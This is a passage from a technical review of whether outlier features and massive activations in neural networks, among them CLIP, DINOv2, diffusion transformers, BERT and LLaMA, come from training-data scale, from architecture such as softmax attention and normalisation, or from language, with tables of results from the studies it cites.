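The high-norm tokens in PVT-b2 may not have the same cause as those in DINOv2. They were worse than ordinary tokens for identifying the image's class (63.5% against 69.3%), and no more likely to be on patches that resembled their neighbours. A classifier could predict a high-norm token's position in the image with 100% accuracy, compared with 38% for ordinary tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest that these high-norm tokens preserve the coarse layout of the image.

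A simpler possibility is that PVT's outlier is nearly always in the same cell. The final grid has 7 by 7 cells for an image of standard size, so the 2% of tokens with the highest norms amount to about one token per image. If that token's cell rarely changes, a classifier can predict its position without learning anything about the layout. The way convolutions treat the edge of the image, for instance, could produce an outlier in a fixed cell. It would still be an outlier in a model trained on ImageNet-1k, but it would be little evidence about outliers in plain vision transformers.

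In Swin, the high norms were clustered on meaningful parts of the image instead of scattered across background patches. High-norm tokens predicted the image's class slightly better than ordinary tokens (76.2% against 74.1%) and also reconstructed their own patch's pixels slightly better. This looks more like a network giving longer vectors to informative patches than one reusing redundant patches.

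Earlier research on quantisation had found that the range of values in vision transformers varies widely between feature dimensions. *FQ-ViT* (2021) measured these ranges near the end of Swin-B. The widest was 622.5 and the median was 15.5, a ratio of 40. In a ResNet152, the corresponding figures were 21.6 and 4.2, a ratio of 5. Public versions of Swin-B exist for both ImageNet-1k and the larger ImageNet-22k, so this result does not show that the smaller dataset is enough to produce such uneven ranges.

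*RepQ-ViT* (2022) reports a milder case in DeiT-S, trained only on ImageNet-1k. Among 51 neighbouring dimensions after the first normalisation layer, the average range was 7.1 and the widest was 22.2. The widest range is about three times the average, which is uneven enough to make rounding difficult but far less extreme than the outliers in language models. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) also reports distinct outliers in a ViT-S/16, which appear as soon as the network has turned the patches into vectors.

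### Image generators

Some of the clearest outlier features in image models occur in diffusion transformers. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting with pure noise and removing a little at each of many steps, guided by text or a class label. Older diffusion models mostly used a U-Net, a largely convolutional network that shrinks the image and enlarges it again. A diffusion transformer divides the noisy image into patches and processes them as tokens.

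Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, Flux and the earlier DiT-XL. In each model, a few fixed feature dimensions had very large values at every image token. In Stable Diffusion 3, for example, dimension 810 of 1,536 had these large values. The paper calls them massive activations, but because they occur in the same dimensions at every token, they are closer to outlier features.

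Much of the pattern comes from a specific part of the architecture. Each layer multiplies its result by a vector of scaling factors before adding it to the running sum:

$$z^{k+1} = z^{k} + \alpha_k \odot D_k(z^{k}, t), \qquad \alpha_k = \text{MLP}_k(t, c).$$

Here $z^k$ is the state entering layer $k$, $D_k$ is the layer's computation, and $\odot$ multiplies each feature dimension separately. A small network, $\text{MLP}_k$, computes the scaling factors from the current step $t$ and the text or label $c$. In Stable Diffusion 3, the scaling factor for dimension 810 was far larger than most others, so it strongly amplified each layer's contribution to that dimension.

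Gan and colleagues then tested what affects the size of the outliers. It stayed near 150 across 1,000 text prompts but varied much more with the denoising step, growing as the picture became less noisy. When they set the outlier dimensions to zero in one layer, the generated pictures kept their objects and layout but lost fine details such as hair and texture. Zeroing an equal number of random dimensions had almost no visible effect.

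The outliers also cause a problem when researchers use these networks to analyse images instead of generating them. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* that a few large values shared by all tokens make the vectors of different patches point in nearly the same direction, which makes the patches harder to tell apart.

Most of these generators trained on large web collections, so their outliers are consistent with the data-scale claim. DiT-XL is the exception, because its publicly released models learned to generate ImageNet-1k images from class labels. Only the transformer learned from ImageNet-1k alone, however, since it works on images compressed by a separately trained autoencoder.

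Gan and colleagues found that the outliers in DiT-XL also appeared early, before 50,000 training steps, and that smaller versions of the model had them too. The original DiT training procedure uses 256 images per step, so 50,000 steps amount to about ten passes over ImageNet-1k. If Gan and colleagues followed that procedure, the outliers appeared without a large dataset or long training.

*Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) reports large values in fixed dimensions in all the diffusion transformers tested, including DiT-XL, but none in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a U-Net trained on a large part of LAION's web images. This also suggests that data scale is not the main cause of outliers, since DiT-XL has them despite being trained on less data than Stable Diffusion 2.1.

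This is good evidence that architecture can produce outlier features without web-scale data, but it applies only indirectly to image encoders, because CLIP's encoders and ordinary ImageNet classifiers do not compute scaling factors from a noise level. The link between scaling and outliers seems to hold widely among generators. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) also describes the large values in diffusion transformers as tied to this kind of modulation, and it covers newer designs, including one with a simplified form of attention.

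### Comparing the models

The table lists the main models, ordered by training set. The last column shows whether each result fits the claim that large, diverse training data causes outliers.

| Model | Training set | Training task | Size | Outliers | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | ImageNet-1k | Labels | B | No outlier features in the output | Yes |
| DINO | ImageNet-1k | Self-supervised | S, B | No high-norm tokens | Yes |
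| MAE | ImageNet-1k | Filling in patches | L | No massive activations, but one dimension large at every token | No |
| DeiT3 | ImageNet-1k | Labels | S | Bright spots in attention maps | Unclear |
| PVT | ImageNet-1k | Labels | All but the smallest | High-norm tokens | No |
| DiT-XL | ImageNet-1k | Removing noise | XL | Outlier features | No |
| DeiT-III | ImageNet-22k | Labels | B | High-norm tokens | If 14 million images are enough |
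| DINOv2 | ImageNet-22k | Self-supervised | L | High-norm tokens | If 14 million images are enough |
| DINOv2 | LVD-142M | Self-supervised | S | No massive activations | No |
| DINOv2 | LVD-142M | Self-supervised | B | High-norm tokens before the last layer, none in the output | Unclear |
| DINOv2 | LVD-142M | Self-supervised | L | Massive activations | Yes |
| DINOv2 | LVD-142M | Self-supervised | g | High-norm tokens | Yes |
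| CLIP | OpenAI's data | Captions | L | Massive activations | Yes |
| OpenCLIP | LAION-2B | Captions | B | High-norm tokens | Yes |

Web-scale training seems to make outliers more common, though some web-scale models lack them and some models trained on less data have them. *DINOv3* (2025) describes another web-scale model, with about 7 billion parameters. Its training set, LVD-1689M, was drawn from roughly 17 billion public Instagram images, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025). The model had more than one kind of outlier. Without registers, it had high-norm tokens in background areas. It also developed a few feature dimensions that were large across all patches and images and grew during training.

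Within the DINOv2 family, network size appears to matter more than dataset size. The ViT-L trained on 14 million images had high-norm tokens in its output, while the ViT-B trained on 142 million did not. DINO ViT-B, trained on less than a hundredth as many images as DINOv2 ViT-B, did not have them either. The public DINO transformers come only in sizes S and B, so it remains unclear whether a ViT-L would develop high-norm tokens on ImageNet-1k. Training a DINOv2 ViT-L on ImageNet-1k for as many steps as on ImageNet-22k would separate the effect of network size from that of the data.

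Crabbé and colleagues measured a kurtosis of about 4 at the output of their supervised vision transformers, and no later study contradicts this. But the data-scale argument holds only if ImageNet-1k training in general, not just supervised training of a few designs, leaves a network without outlier features. Among the exceptions, MAE ViT-L is the most direct challenge to this premise because it is a plain vision transformer, without the scaling factors of DiT-XL or the convolutional stages of PVT. If dimension 927 is still large in its final output, the premise is false even by Crabbé and colleagues' own measure.

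## Whether outliers need a transformer

Crabbé and colleagues argue that outlier features do not require a transformer, because CLIP's ResNets also have them. Research on language models instead traces outliers to parts of the transformer, especially attention and normalisation. If that is right, a transformer could develop outliers whatever data it trains on, and the outliers in CLIP's ResNets would need a separate explanation.

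### How attention can produce large activations

An attention head computes three vectors from each token's activations: a query, a key and a value. Its output for token $t$ is a weighted average of the values $v_i$, and the weights depend on how well the query of token $t$ matches each key:

$$o_t = \sum_i p_{t,i}\,v_i, \qquad p_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{t,j}}}, \qquad s_{t,i} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

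The second formula, which turns scores into weights, is the softmax function. Because the weights are positive and sum to one, a head cannot give every token zero weight. This is a problem when the head has no useful information to add, for instance because the pattern it detects is not in the input.

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort explain outliers as a by-product of the way heads get round this limit:

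1. The head puts almost all its weight on a token that carries little information, such as a full stop or a patch of background. Training makes this token's value vector small, so the head adds almost nothing to the running sum.
2. Such an uneven split requires a large gap between this token's score and the scores of the others.
3. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector before the head computes its scores. To stand out afterwards, the token needs a very large activation beforehand. This comes from the previous layer's feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately.
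4. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so training can always bring the head's output a little closer to zero by widening the gap. The outliers therefore keep growing as training continues.

In a vision transformer with 196 patches and a class token, an attention head that gives one token 99% of its weight and splits the rest evenly needs a score gap of $\ln(99 \times 196)$, or about 9.9, between that token and the others. For 99.9% the gap is about 12.2, and for 100% it would be infinite.

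A large activation helps create this gap because it makes the token's normalised vector nearly constant. Sun and colleagues found that the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507. Suppose a token has these values in two feature dimensions and about 0.2 in the other 4,094. Normalisation in this model divides the vector by its root mean square, here about 46, so the two large entries become 55 and −32 and the others shrink to about 0.004. The token's key then depends almost entirely on two numbers that hardly change from text to text, so a head can learn queries that match it in any text.

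Bondarenko and colleagues found the predicted pattern in BERT, an early language model from Google. More than 97% of the outliers in two late layers were at separator tokens, full stops and commas. Attention heads linked to the outlier dimensions put nearly all their weight on these tokens, whose value vectors were small. The pattern was similar in a ViT-S/16 trained on ImageNet-1k. Its outliers were mostly on uninformative patches, often near the edge of the image, and a head in the next layer put most of its attention on the same patches. These patches had smaller value vectors than the others, though not as close to zero as in BERT.

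Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, the tokens with massive activations added nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position and for every text they tried. They call this constant an implicit bias. Their account differs slightly from that of Bondarenko and colleagues, in which the head adds nothing.

Both accounts concern extreme values at a few tokens, so they fit massive activations better than outlier features. Kaul and colleagues argue that heavy attention to the first token in GPT2-Medium could explain the extreme values at that token, but not the feature dimensions that are large at every token.

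### Changing attention while keeping the data

If the softmax account is correct, giving heads an easier way to add nothing should shrink the outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two ways. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$p' = \text{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,p + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \gamma \le 0,\quad \zeta \ge 1.$$

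With $\gamma = -0.003$ and $\zeta = 1$, every weight below about 0.003 becomes exactly zero. In the vision transformer with 197 tokens, a score gap of about 5 between one token and the rest is enough to zero the other 196 weights. A clipped weight also sends back no error signal, so training stops widening the gap.

The second method, gated attention, multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that a small added network computes from the token's activations. A number close to zero effectively switches the head off for that token.

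In BERT, clipped softmax reduced the largest activation from 735 to 21.5, and gated attention reduced it to 39.2. Both versions predicted text slightly better than the original. Stretching the attention weights only at the upper end, so that they could reach exactly one but not zero, left the largest activation at 741. This is good evidence for the account, since stretching reduced the largest activation only when it allowed exact zeros.

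The vision transformer results are more complicated. Outliers are already present once the network has turned the image patches into vectors, so Bondarenko and colleagues also tried adding a normalisation layer at that point. Every model was trained on ImageNet-1k, and the table shows averages over two training runs.

| Attention | Extra normalisation | Accuracy | Accuracy in 8-bit | Largest activation | Kurtosis |
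|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 80.8% | 69.2% | 359 | 1,018 |
| Clipped softmax | No | 80.2% | 78.7% | 69 | 26 |
| Gated | No | 80.6% | 79.2% | 86 | 23 |
| Standard | Yes | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81 | 25 |
| Clipped softmax | Yes | 80.9% | 79.8% | 74 | 23 |
| Gated | Yes | 81.0% | 79.8% | 80 | 20 |

Either change to attention reduced the largest activation to a quarter of its original size or less, with the same images. But one extra normalisation layer reduced it almost as much with ordinary softmax, and changing attention as well made little further difference. So a vision transformer can use ordinary softmax without developing outliers this large. The need for attention to add nothing is at most one of the causes, and it apparently produces such outliers only with certain kinds of normalisation.

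These kurtosis values cannot be compared with those of CLIP encoders. A single vector in ViT-S has 384 entries, so its kurtosis cannot exceed 384, and a value of 1,018 must have been computed over many tokens. Bondarenko and colleagues also measured the outputs of the attention layers rather than the encoder's final output. Even so, the first row shows strong outliers in a plain vision transformer that was not trained on web-scale data.

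Clipped softmax failed in OPT, a family of language models from Meta. Compared with a standard model trained with the same settings, it reduced the largest activation in the 125-million-parameter version only from 88 to 63, and raised kurtosis from about 2,100 to 19,700. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for this. Gated attention reduced the largest activation to 8.7 in the same model, and from 428 to 67 in the 1.3-billion-parameter version.

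Sun and colleagues tested their own account by giving each attention head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that belong to no token:

$$\text{Attention} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\, k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^{\top} \end{bmatrix}.$$

A head can put its spare attention weight on the added key $k'$, and the added value $v'$ supplies the constant bias. The experiment compared a standard GPT-2 model, one with an extra token at the start of every text, and one with these explicit biases, each trained on about 2 billion tokens. All three reached the same validation score. Massive activations disappeared only in the model with explicit biases, where most of the attention went to the added keys.

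Three related designs did not remove the massive activations. The first fixed both $k'$ and $v'$ at zero, which lets a head move attention weight off every token but adds no constant to its output. The second added a learned feature to every query and key, and the third added a learned constant to the head's output. The first and third failures suggest that neither a way to move attention off the tokens nor a constant output is enough by itself. A fixed key of zero also makes it hard to move attention off the tokens, because its score is always zero and the head has to push every other score far below zero.

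Registers, the extra tokens that remove high-norm patches from vision transformers, may work in the same way as explicit biases. Darcet and colleagues proposed that registers store information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced each register's output at every layer of DINOv2 with its average over 10,000 images. This removed any image-specific information from the registers, but accuracy on ImageNet-1k changed by at most 0.2 points in all four model sizes. The models evidently used the registers as constants, at least for classification.

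### Normalisation and the layer where massive activations form

Most modern transformers use a "pre-norm" design, which normalises the input to each block but not the running sum. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) examines how massive activations arise in this design. This is a different group from the Sun and colleagues who named massive activations.

They found that one or two early blocks write the large values into the running sum, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the early block is a feed-forward block that acts as an amplifier. For a token that triggers it, the output in an affected feature dimension is approximately

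$$\text{output} \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde{h})^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the token's normalised vector, $s$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $\lambda$ is a large constant. A normalised vector in this model has a length of 64. If it points exactly along $s$, the squared term is 4,096, whereas for a random direction it is typically about 1. All the affected dimensions share nearly the same $s$, so they become large together.

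The first token of a text reliably triggers the amplifier because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always one, so attention reduces to a fixed matrix multiplication that turns the token's vector towards $s$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 vocabulary items in first position, 99.65% of them developed massive activations.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also traced massive activations to a single early layer in each model: layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues independently found the same layer in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-4B, the layer stayed the same for texts of about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens and for tasks from mathematics to open-ended writing. When Shi and colleagues removed that layer's feed-forward block, large activations still appeared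 but faded in later layers. When they removed only the normalisation before the block, the massive activations persisted but were much smaller.

Shi and colleagues found such a layer in every model they examined, across sizes and families, and take this as a sign of a shared architectural mechanism. It is weak evidence for that, because all the models were also trained on very large text datasets to predict text, so the data or the training task could also be the shared cause.

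The ablations by Sun, Canziani and colleagues are more informative. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time:

| Design | Largest activation | Heads with an attention sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm model | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
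| The same, but normalising only queries and keys at the input | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A bounded function of each entry instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 688 | 58.9% | 12.5 |
| More attention layers instead of feed-forward blocks | 637 | 73.9% | 10.8 |
| Gates on heads, computed from the token's state | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Gates on heads, with fixed values | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |

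With the same data, changing only the normalisation reduced the largest activation by a factor of about 40, which chance differences between training runs could hardly explain. Gates that depend on the token's state also had a large effect, as the softmax account predicts. Fixed gates had a much smaller effect, presumably because a head needs to switch off for some inputs and not others.

The first four rows contradict part of that account. When the massive activations shrank, attention sinks stayed about as common or became more common, so a head can put its spare weight on one token without massive activations. They seem to be the method that a pre-norm model happens to learn. The amplifying feed-forward block isn't necessary either, since activations in models without one still grew past 600, gradually over many layers.

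In this design, doubling the training text to 200 billion tokens halved the largest activation, to 1,848. But every model in the study was a transformer trained on billions of tokens, so the results show how design controls massive activations in large language models, but not whether a small dataset would have been enough to produce them.

### The attention layer in CLIP's ResNets

A standard ResNet ends by averaging each feature over all positions in the image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes how OpenAI replaced this step in CLIP's ResNets with a layer of transformer-style multi-head attention. The query comes from the average over all positions, and the keys and values come from the individual positions. According to *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), this is a standard transformer attention module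 except that it outputs only one token. A linear layer then maps the result into the space shared by images and text (*CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia*, 2024).

Crabbé and colleagues measured kurtosis after all these steps. The high values they found in CLIP ResNets are therefore evidence of outlier features in a mostly convolutional network, but not in a network without attention.

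Still, attention pooling is not an obvious cause. Under the softmax account, large activations should appear in the input to an attention layer, where they help a head concentrate its weight. Crabbé and colleagues found them in the output, which does not feed into another attention layer. The final linear layer is a simpler possible explanation, because its learned bias can add the same large number to one coordinate for every image.

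The supervised ResNets share CLIP's modified design, including attention pooling, but have a kurtosis of about 3. Attention pooling is therefore not enough to produce outlier features, although it could be necessary. Researchers could test this by training a CLIP ResNet with ordinary average pooling on the same web data, or by looking for outlier features before the pooling layer in existing CLIP ResNets. Until then, the CLIP ResNets support a narrower version of the third premise, that outlier features do not require a full transformer.

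### Networks without attention

Some language models, such as Mamba, work without softmax attention. Mamba processes text one token at a time and updates an internal state by a formula that depends on the current token. *Mamba-PTQ* (2024) reports outlier channels, another name for outlier features, in these recurrent models. This suggests that outlier features can arise without softmax. But Mamba models are also trained on very large collections of text, so data scale remains a possible cause. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers an intermediate case, models that combine ordinary attention with a linear form that needs less computation, and notes that earlier research looked almost exclusively at models with full attention.

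Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, looked for large activations in small networks trained on small datasets, including two networks without attention. One was a residual MLP (multilayer perceptron), in which each layer multiplies the whole vector by a learned matrix, sets negative values to zero and adds the result to the running sum. The other was a ResNet18, a small convolutional network.

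| Network | Training data | Large activations |
|---|---|---|
| Residual MLP | MNIST, 60,000 images of handwritten digits | From the first layer onwards |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR10, 50,000 small photographs in ten classes | Grow with each layer, to about 15,000 |
| ViT Tiny | CIFAR10 | From the early layers onwards |
| ViT Small | Imagenette, roughly 10,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes | In the class token, up to about 2,000 |
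| Small GPT | Texts by Shakespeare | In every token, up to about 6,000 |

All three image datasets are less than a twentieth the size of ImageNet-1k, and none is diverse. If these activations are the same phenomenon as the outliers in large models, then outliers don't require a transformer or any attention layer, and the third premise is true. But outliers wouldn't require a large, diverse training set either, so the conclusion of the data-scale argument would be false as a general claim.

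#### The proposed link to adversarial robustness

Fahradyan and colleagues propose that massive activations make networks more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are tiny input changes chosen to cause a wrong answer. CLIP's robustness is different because it concerns naturally different pictures, such as sketches. Earlier work had found that some networks become resistant to attacks long after their ordinary accuracy stops improving. Fahradyan and colleagues found that massive activations grew during the same late phase.

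Their explanation uses the geometry of networks whose neurons output zero for negative inputs. A neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches on or off where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. These switching boundaries divide the space of inputs into regions, and within each region the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The distance from a vector $x$ to a neuron's boundary is

$$\text{dist} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

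If one entry $x_k$ is enormous and the neuron gives it a noticeable weight, $w \cdot x$ is also large, and a small change to the input cannot switch the neuron. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that every boundary is more than a distance $\delta$ away if

$$|x_k| > \max_i \frac{\delta\,\|w_i\| + |b_i|}{|w_{i,k}| - \eta\,\|w_{i,-k}\|},$$

where $w_{i,-k}$ is the weight vector of neuron $i$ without entry $k$, and the rest of $x$ has a length of less than $\eta\,|x_k|$. For example, suppose a neuron has no bias, a weight vector of length 1 and a weight of 0.1 on the massive entry. With $\eta = 0.05$, an activation of 20 keeps the vector at least 1 away from that neuron's boundary.

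The proof requires every neuron's weight on the massive entry to be large enough to make the denominator positive. A single neuron with no weight on this entry breaks the condition, and Fahradyan and colleagues don't report whether trained networks satisfy it. The proof also leaves out attention and normalisation. Even a network that is linear around an input can be easy to attack if its output changes steeply enough.

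The link was tested by setting the largest activations to zero in three trained models and comparing the effect with zeroing the same number of random ones. Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack. Local complexity is the number of switching boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood of the input.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
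|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

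The largest activations clearly matter to these models. However, zeroing them also puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, which could reduce consistency by itself. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in LLaMA2-7B by also fixing the massive activations at their average values, which left accuracy unchanged. The same control in ViT Tiny would show whether resistance to attacks depends on these activations or drops only because zeroing them disrupts the network.

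All three models in the table are transformers. For the residual MLP, Fahradyan and colleagues instead show a two-dimensional slice of the last layer's input space. Zeroing the largest activation raised the number of regions in the slice from 3,083 to 4,558. The increase fits their explanation, but this test is much less systematic than the ones on the transformers.

The attacks on the ResNet18 and the vision transformers were also mild. Fahradyan and colleagues limited the change to each image to 0.0025. If that limit applies to each pixel, it is about a twelfth of the 8/255 usually used in CIFAR10 tests.

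#### Are these the same outliers?

Fahradyan and colleagues track the sum of the three largest activations. This measure is looser than Sun and colleagues' definition of massive activations, which compares each value with the median, because the sum can rise simply when all activations grow. The values in ResNet18 are so large that they probably stand out from the rest, but without the median we can't tell whether they meet Sun and colleagues' definition.

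In the residual MLP, images of the same digit have large activations in the same positions, which differ from digit to digit. The massive activations of language models are in fixed feature dimensions and barely respond to the input. Those in the MLP carry information about the class, so they can't be constant biases. They are not typical outlier features either, since a given dimension may be large for only one of the ten digits. The average kurtosis that Crabbé and colleagues use would still be high for such a network, because they compute it separately for each image.

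The training set-up was also unusual. Fahradyan and colleagues left batch normalisation out of the ResNet18 because earlier work had found that it prevents the late rise in robustness. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using its mean and variance over a batch of images, and both standard ResNets and CLIP's use it. They trained all the networks with Adam, an optimiser that other researchers suspect of causing outliers, and continued well after accuracy levelled off. An ordinary ImageNet ResNet trained for 90 passes over the data with batch normalisation may therefore never develop such activations.

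The missing batch normalisation may explain more than the small datasets do. In a standard ResNet, it rescales each block's output just before that output is added to the running sum. Sun, Canziani and colleagues added an extra normalisation at the same point in their language models, which reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Without such a step, nothing limits how much a block can add, and activations in the ResNet18 grow gradually, much as they do in those of Sun, Canziani and colleagues' models that lack amplifying feed-forward blocks. Fahradyan and colleagues also trained an MLP without residual connections, in which large activations appeared in the first layer and then faded. These results suggest that an unrestrained running sum, rather than attention, lets large activations build up and persist. Training the same ResNet18 with and without batch normalisation, and comparing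 the ratio of its largest activation to the median, would test this directly.

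## Whether outliers need language

The fourth premise of the data-scale argument is that captions alone do not produce outlier features. Even if that is true, language could still matter. Networks might develop outliers only if they take text as input, or only if text is part of their training signal, as when CLIP matches images to captions. Text might also make outliers more likely without being necessary.

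The outputs of CLIP's image encoders have outlier features, even though the encoders take in only pixels and captions affect them only through the training loss. A network therefore does not need text as input to develop outliers, but it is harder to determine whether it needs text as a training signal.

### The logic of the ImageNet-Captions control

Crabbé and colleagues base the premise on their three ImageNet-Captions encoders, which have a kurtosis near 3. Captions are therefore not sufficient to produce outlier features in this design and with fewer than half a million pictures, but they could still be necessary. Suppose outlier features appear only when an encoder learns from captions and also has many images to learn from. This explanation fits the comparison just as well as data scale does:

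| Training images | Without captions | With captions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k pictures | No outlier features (supervised encoders) | No outlier features (ImageNet-Captions encoders) |
| 12 million or more web images | No clear case | Outlier features (web-trained CLIP encoders) |

Testing an encoder trained on many web images without text would decide between the two explanations. NoCLIP comes closest to such an encoder. It was first trained on the YFCC-15M images without their captions, but its final training on labels may have removed any outlier features.

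The control encoders may also have learned too little for outlier features to form. On the shifted test sets they score 9% or 10%, while the ResNet50s trained on YFCC-15M and CC-12M, which do have outlier features, score 18% and 27%. The gap is smaller on ImageNet (25% to 28%, against 32% and 36%), which suggests that low accuracy may not be the reason. But the control encoders trained on ImageNet pictures, so the ImageNet scores understate the difference in what the encoders learned.

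The style of the text is a less likely explanation, at least for YFCC-15M, whose captions are also Flickr titles and descriptions.

A researcher could test the role of captions more directly by further training two copies of a web-trained CLIP encoder on ImageNet-Captions, one with the captions and one with the labels. If kurtosis fell only in the copy trained with labels, that would show that the training signal affects kurtosis even when the images are the same.

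### Image encoders trained without text

Image-only models are a cleaner test of whether outliers need text. DINOv2 learned without captions or labels, and Sun and colleagues found massive activations in its ViT-L version. DeiT-III, which has high-norm tokens, learned from labels. People chose and named the classes, but the network receives only a class number, which contains no information about what the name means.

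Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, also looked for outliers in a vision transformer. They searched for feature dimensions where the normalisation layers' learned factors and offsets are unusually large across layers, and whose removal does unusual damage. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-22k with labels had two candidates, dimensions 187 and 759. Setting both to zero lowered accuracy on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 92.5% to 84.9%, while removing two random dimensions lowered it only to 92.4%. On the ten-class CIFAR10, removing the candidates made almost no difference, perhaps because even a damaged network can easily distinguish ten classes.

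These models show that massive activations, high-norm tokens and damaging outlier dimensions can all arise without text. They don't show whether the high kurtosis at CLIP's output can also arise without it. All the text-free encoders that Crabbé and colleagues measured finished their training with labelled classification. Measuring the kurtosis of DINOv2's final image vector would help fill the empty cell in the table above.

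### Token frequency

Language could still encourage outliers, because a few words make up much of any text. Puccetti and colleagues attribute the outlier dimensions in language models to this uneven distribution rather than to the transformer design itself.

One study examined BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which learn by filling in hidden words. BERT-base has two outlier dimensions, 308 and 381. Removing them lowered its accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another from 84.5% to 58.4%. Activations in these dimensions tended to be larger for tokens that were common in the training text. For dimension 381, this correlation was strongest in the middle layers, where removing the dimension also did the most damage. For dimension 308, it was strongest in the early layers, although removing the dimension hurt word prediction more in the late layers.

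To test whether token frequency causes outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. They changed how often certain tokens appeared, including the separator, which marks the end of a sentence or passage.

| Training text | Accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
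| Separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Replacing common tokens almost eliminated the damage, as the frequency account predicts. But the replacements turned much of the text into nonsense, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that a worse model may depend less on any one dimension. The middle row fits their account less well, because cutting the number of separators by about a factor of ten made removing the outlier more damaging. They suggest that this model relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one. The table also shows only how much the models depend on these dimensions, not how large the activations are.

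*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer of eight newer models. It counted a dimension as an outlier if its median magnitude across 50,000 pieces of text was among the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 such dimensions.

In Pythia-12B, setting the 36 outlier dimensions to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only those 36 dimensions, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and predicted "the" for nearly a third of the texts. The outliers evidently push the model towards common words, which is a sensible default when the context gives little information about the next word.

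This is the opposite of what Puccetti and colleagues saw in BERT, which predicted common tokens more often after they removed its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the two studies used different types of model and defined outliers differently. Their own account also does not cover OPT-13B, where the effects of the outlier dimensions on the predictions roughly cancel out, or Gemma-9B, which behaves similarly. A model can therefore have outlier dimensions that do not help it predict common words.

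#### What would count as frequency in images?

High-norm tokens in DINOv2 tend to be on kinds of patch that are far more common than others, such as clear sky or a blank wall. This loosely resembles the link between outliers and common tokens in language models, although images have no vocabulary and two patches rarely have exactly the same pixels.

Frequency could also mean how often each subject is pictured. Web collections contain many pictures of popular subjects and very few of obscure ones, while ImageNet-1k has a similar number for each class. If uneven frequency produces outliers, web-trained encoders could have them because of this imbalance, regardless of dataset size. Training two encoders on equally large selections from ImageNet-22k, one balanced and one uneven, would test the effect of imbalance with size held constant.

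The shortcut that Macocco and colleagues describe, in which a language model is right more often by favouring common words, probably does not work for CLIP. CLIP has to pick an image's caption out of all the captions in a batch, and a common caption appears as a wrong answer in proportion to its frequency. Raising the scores of all common captions therefore brings no systematic benefit.

### DNA, proteins and speech

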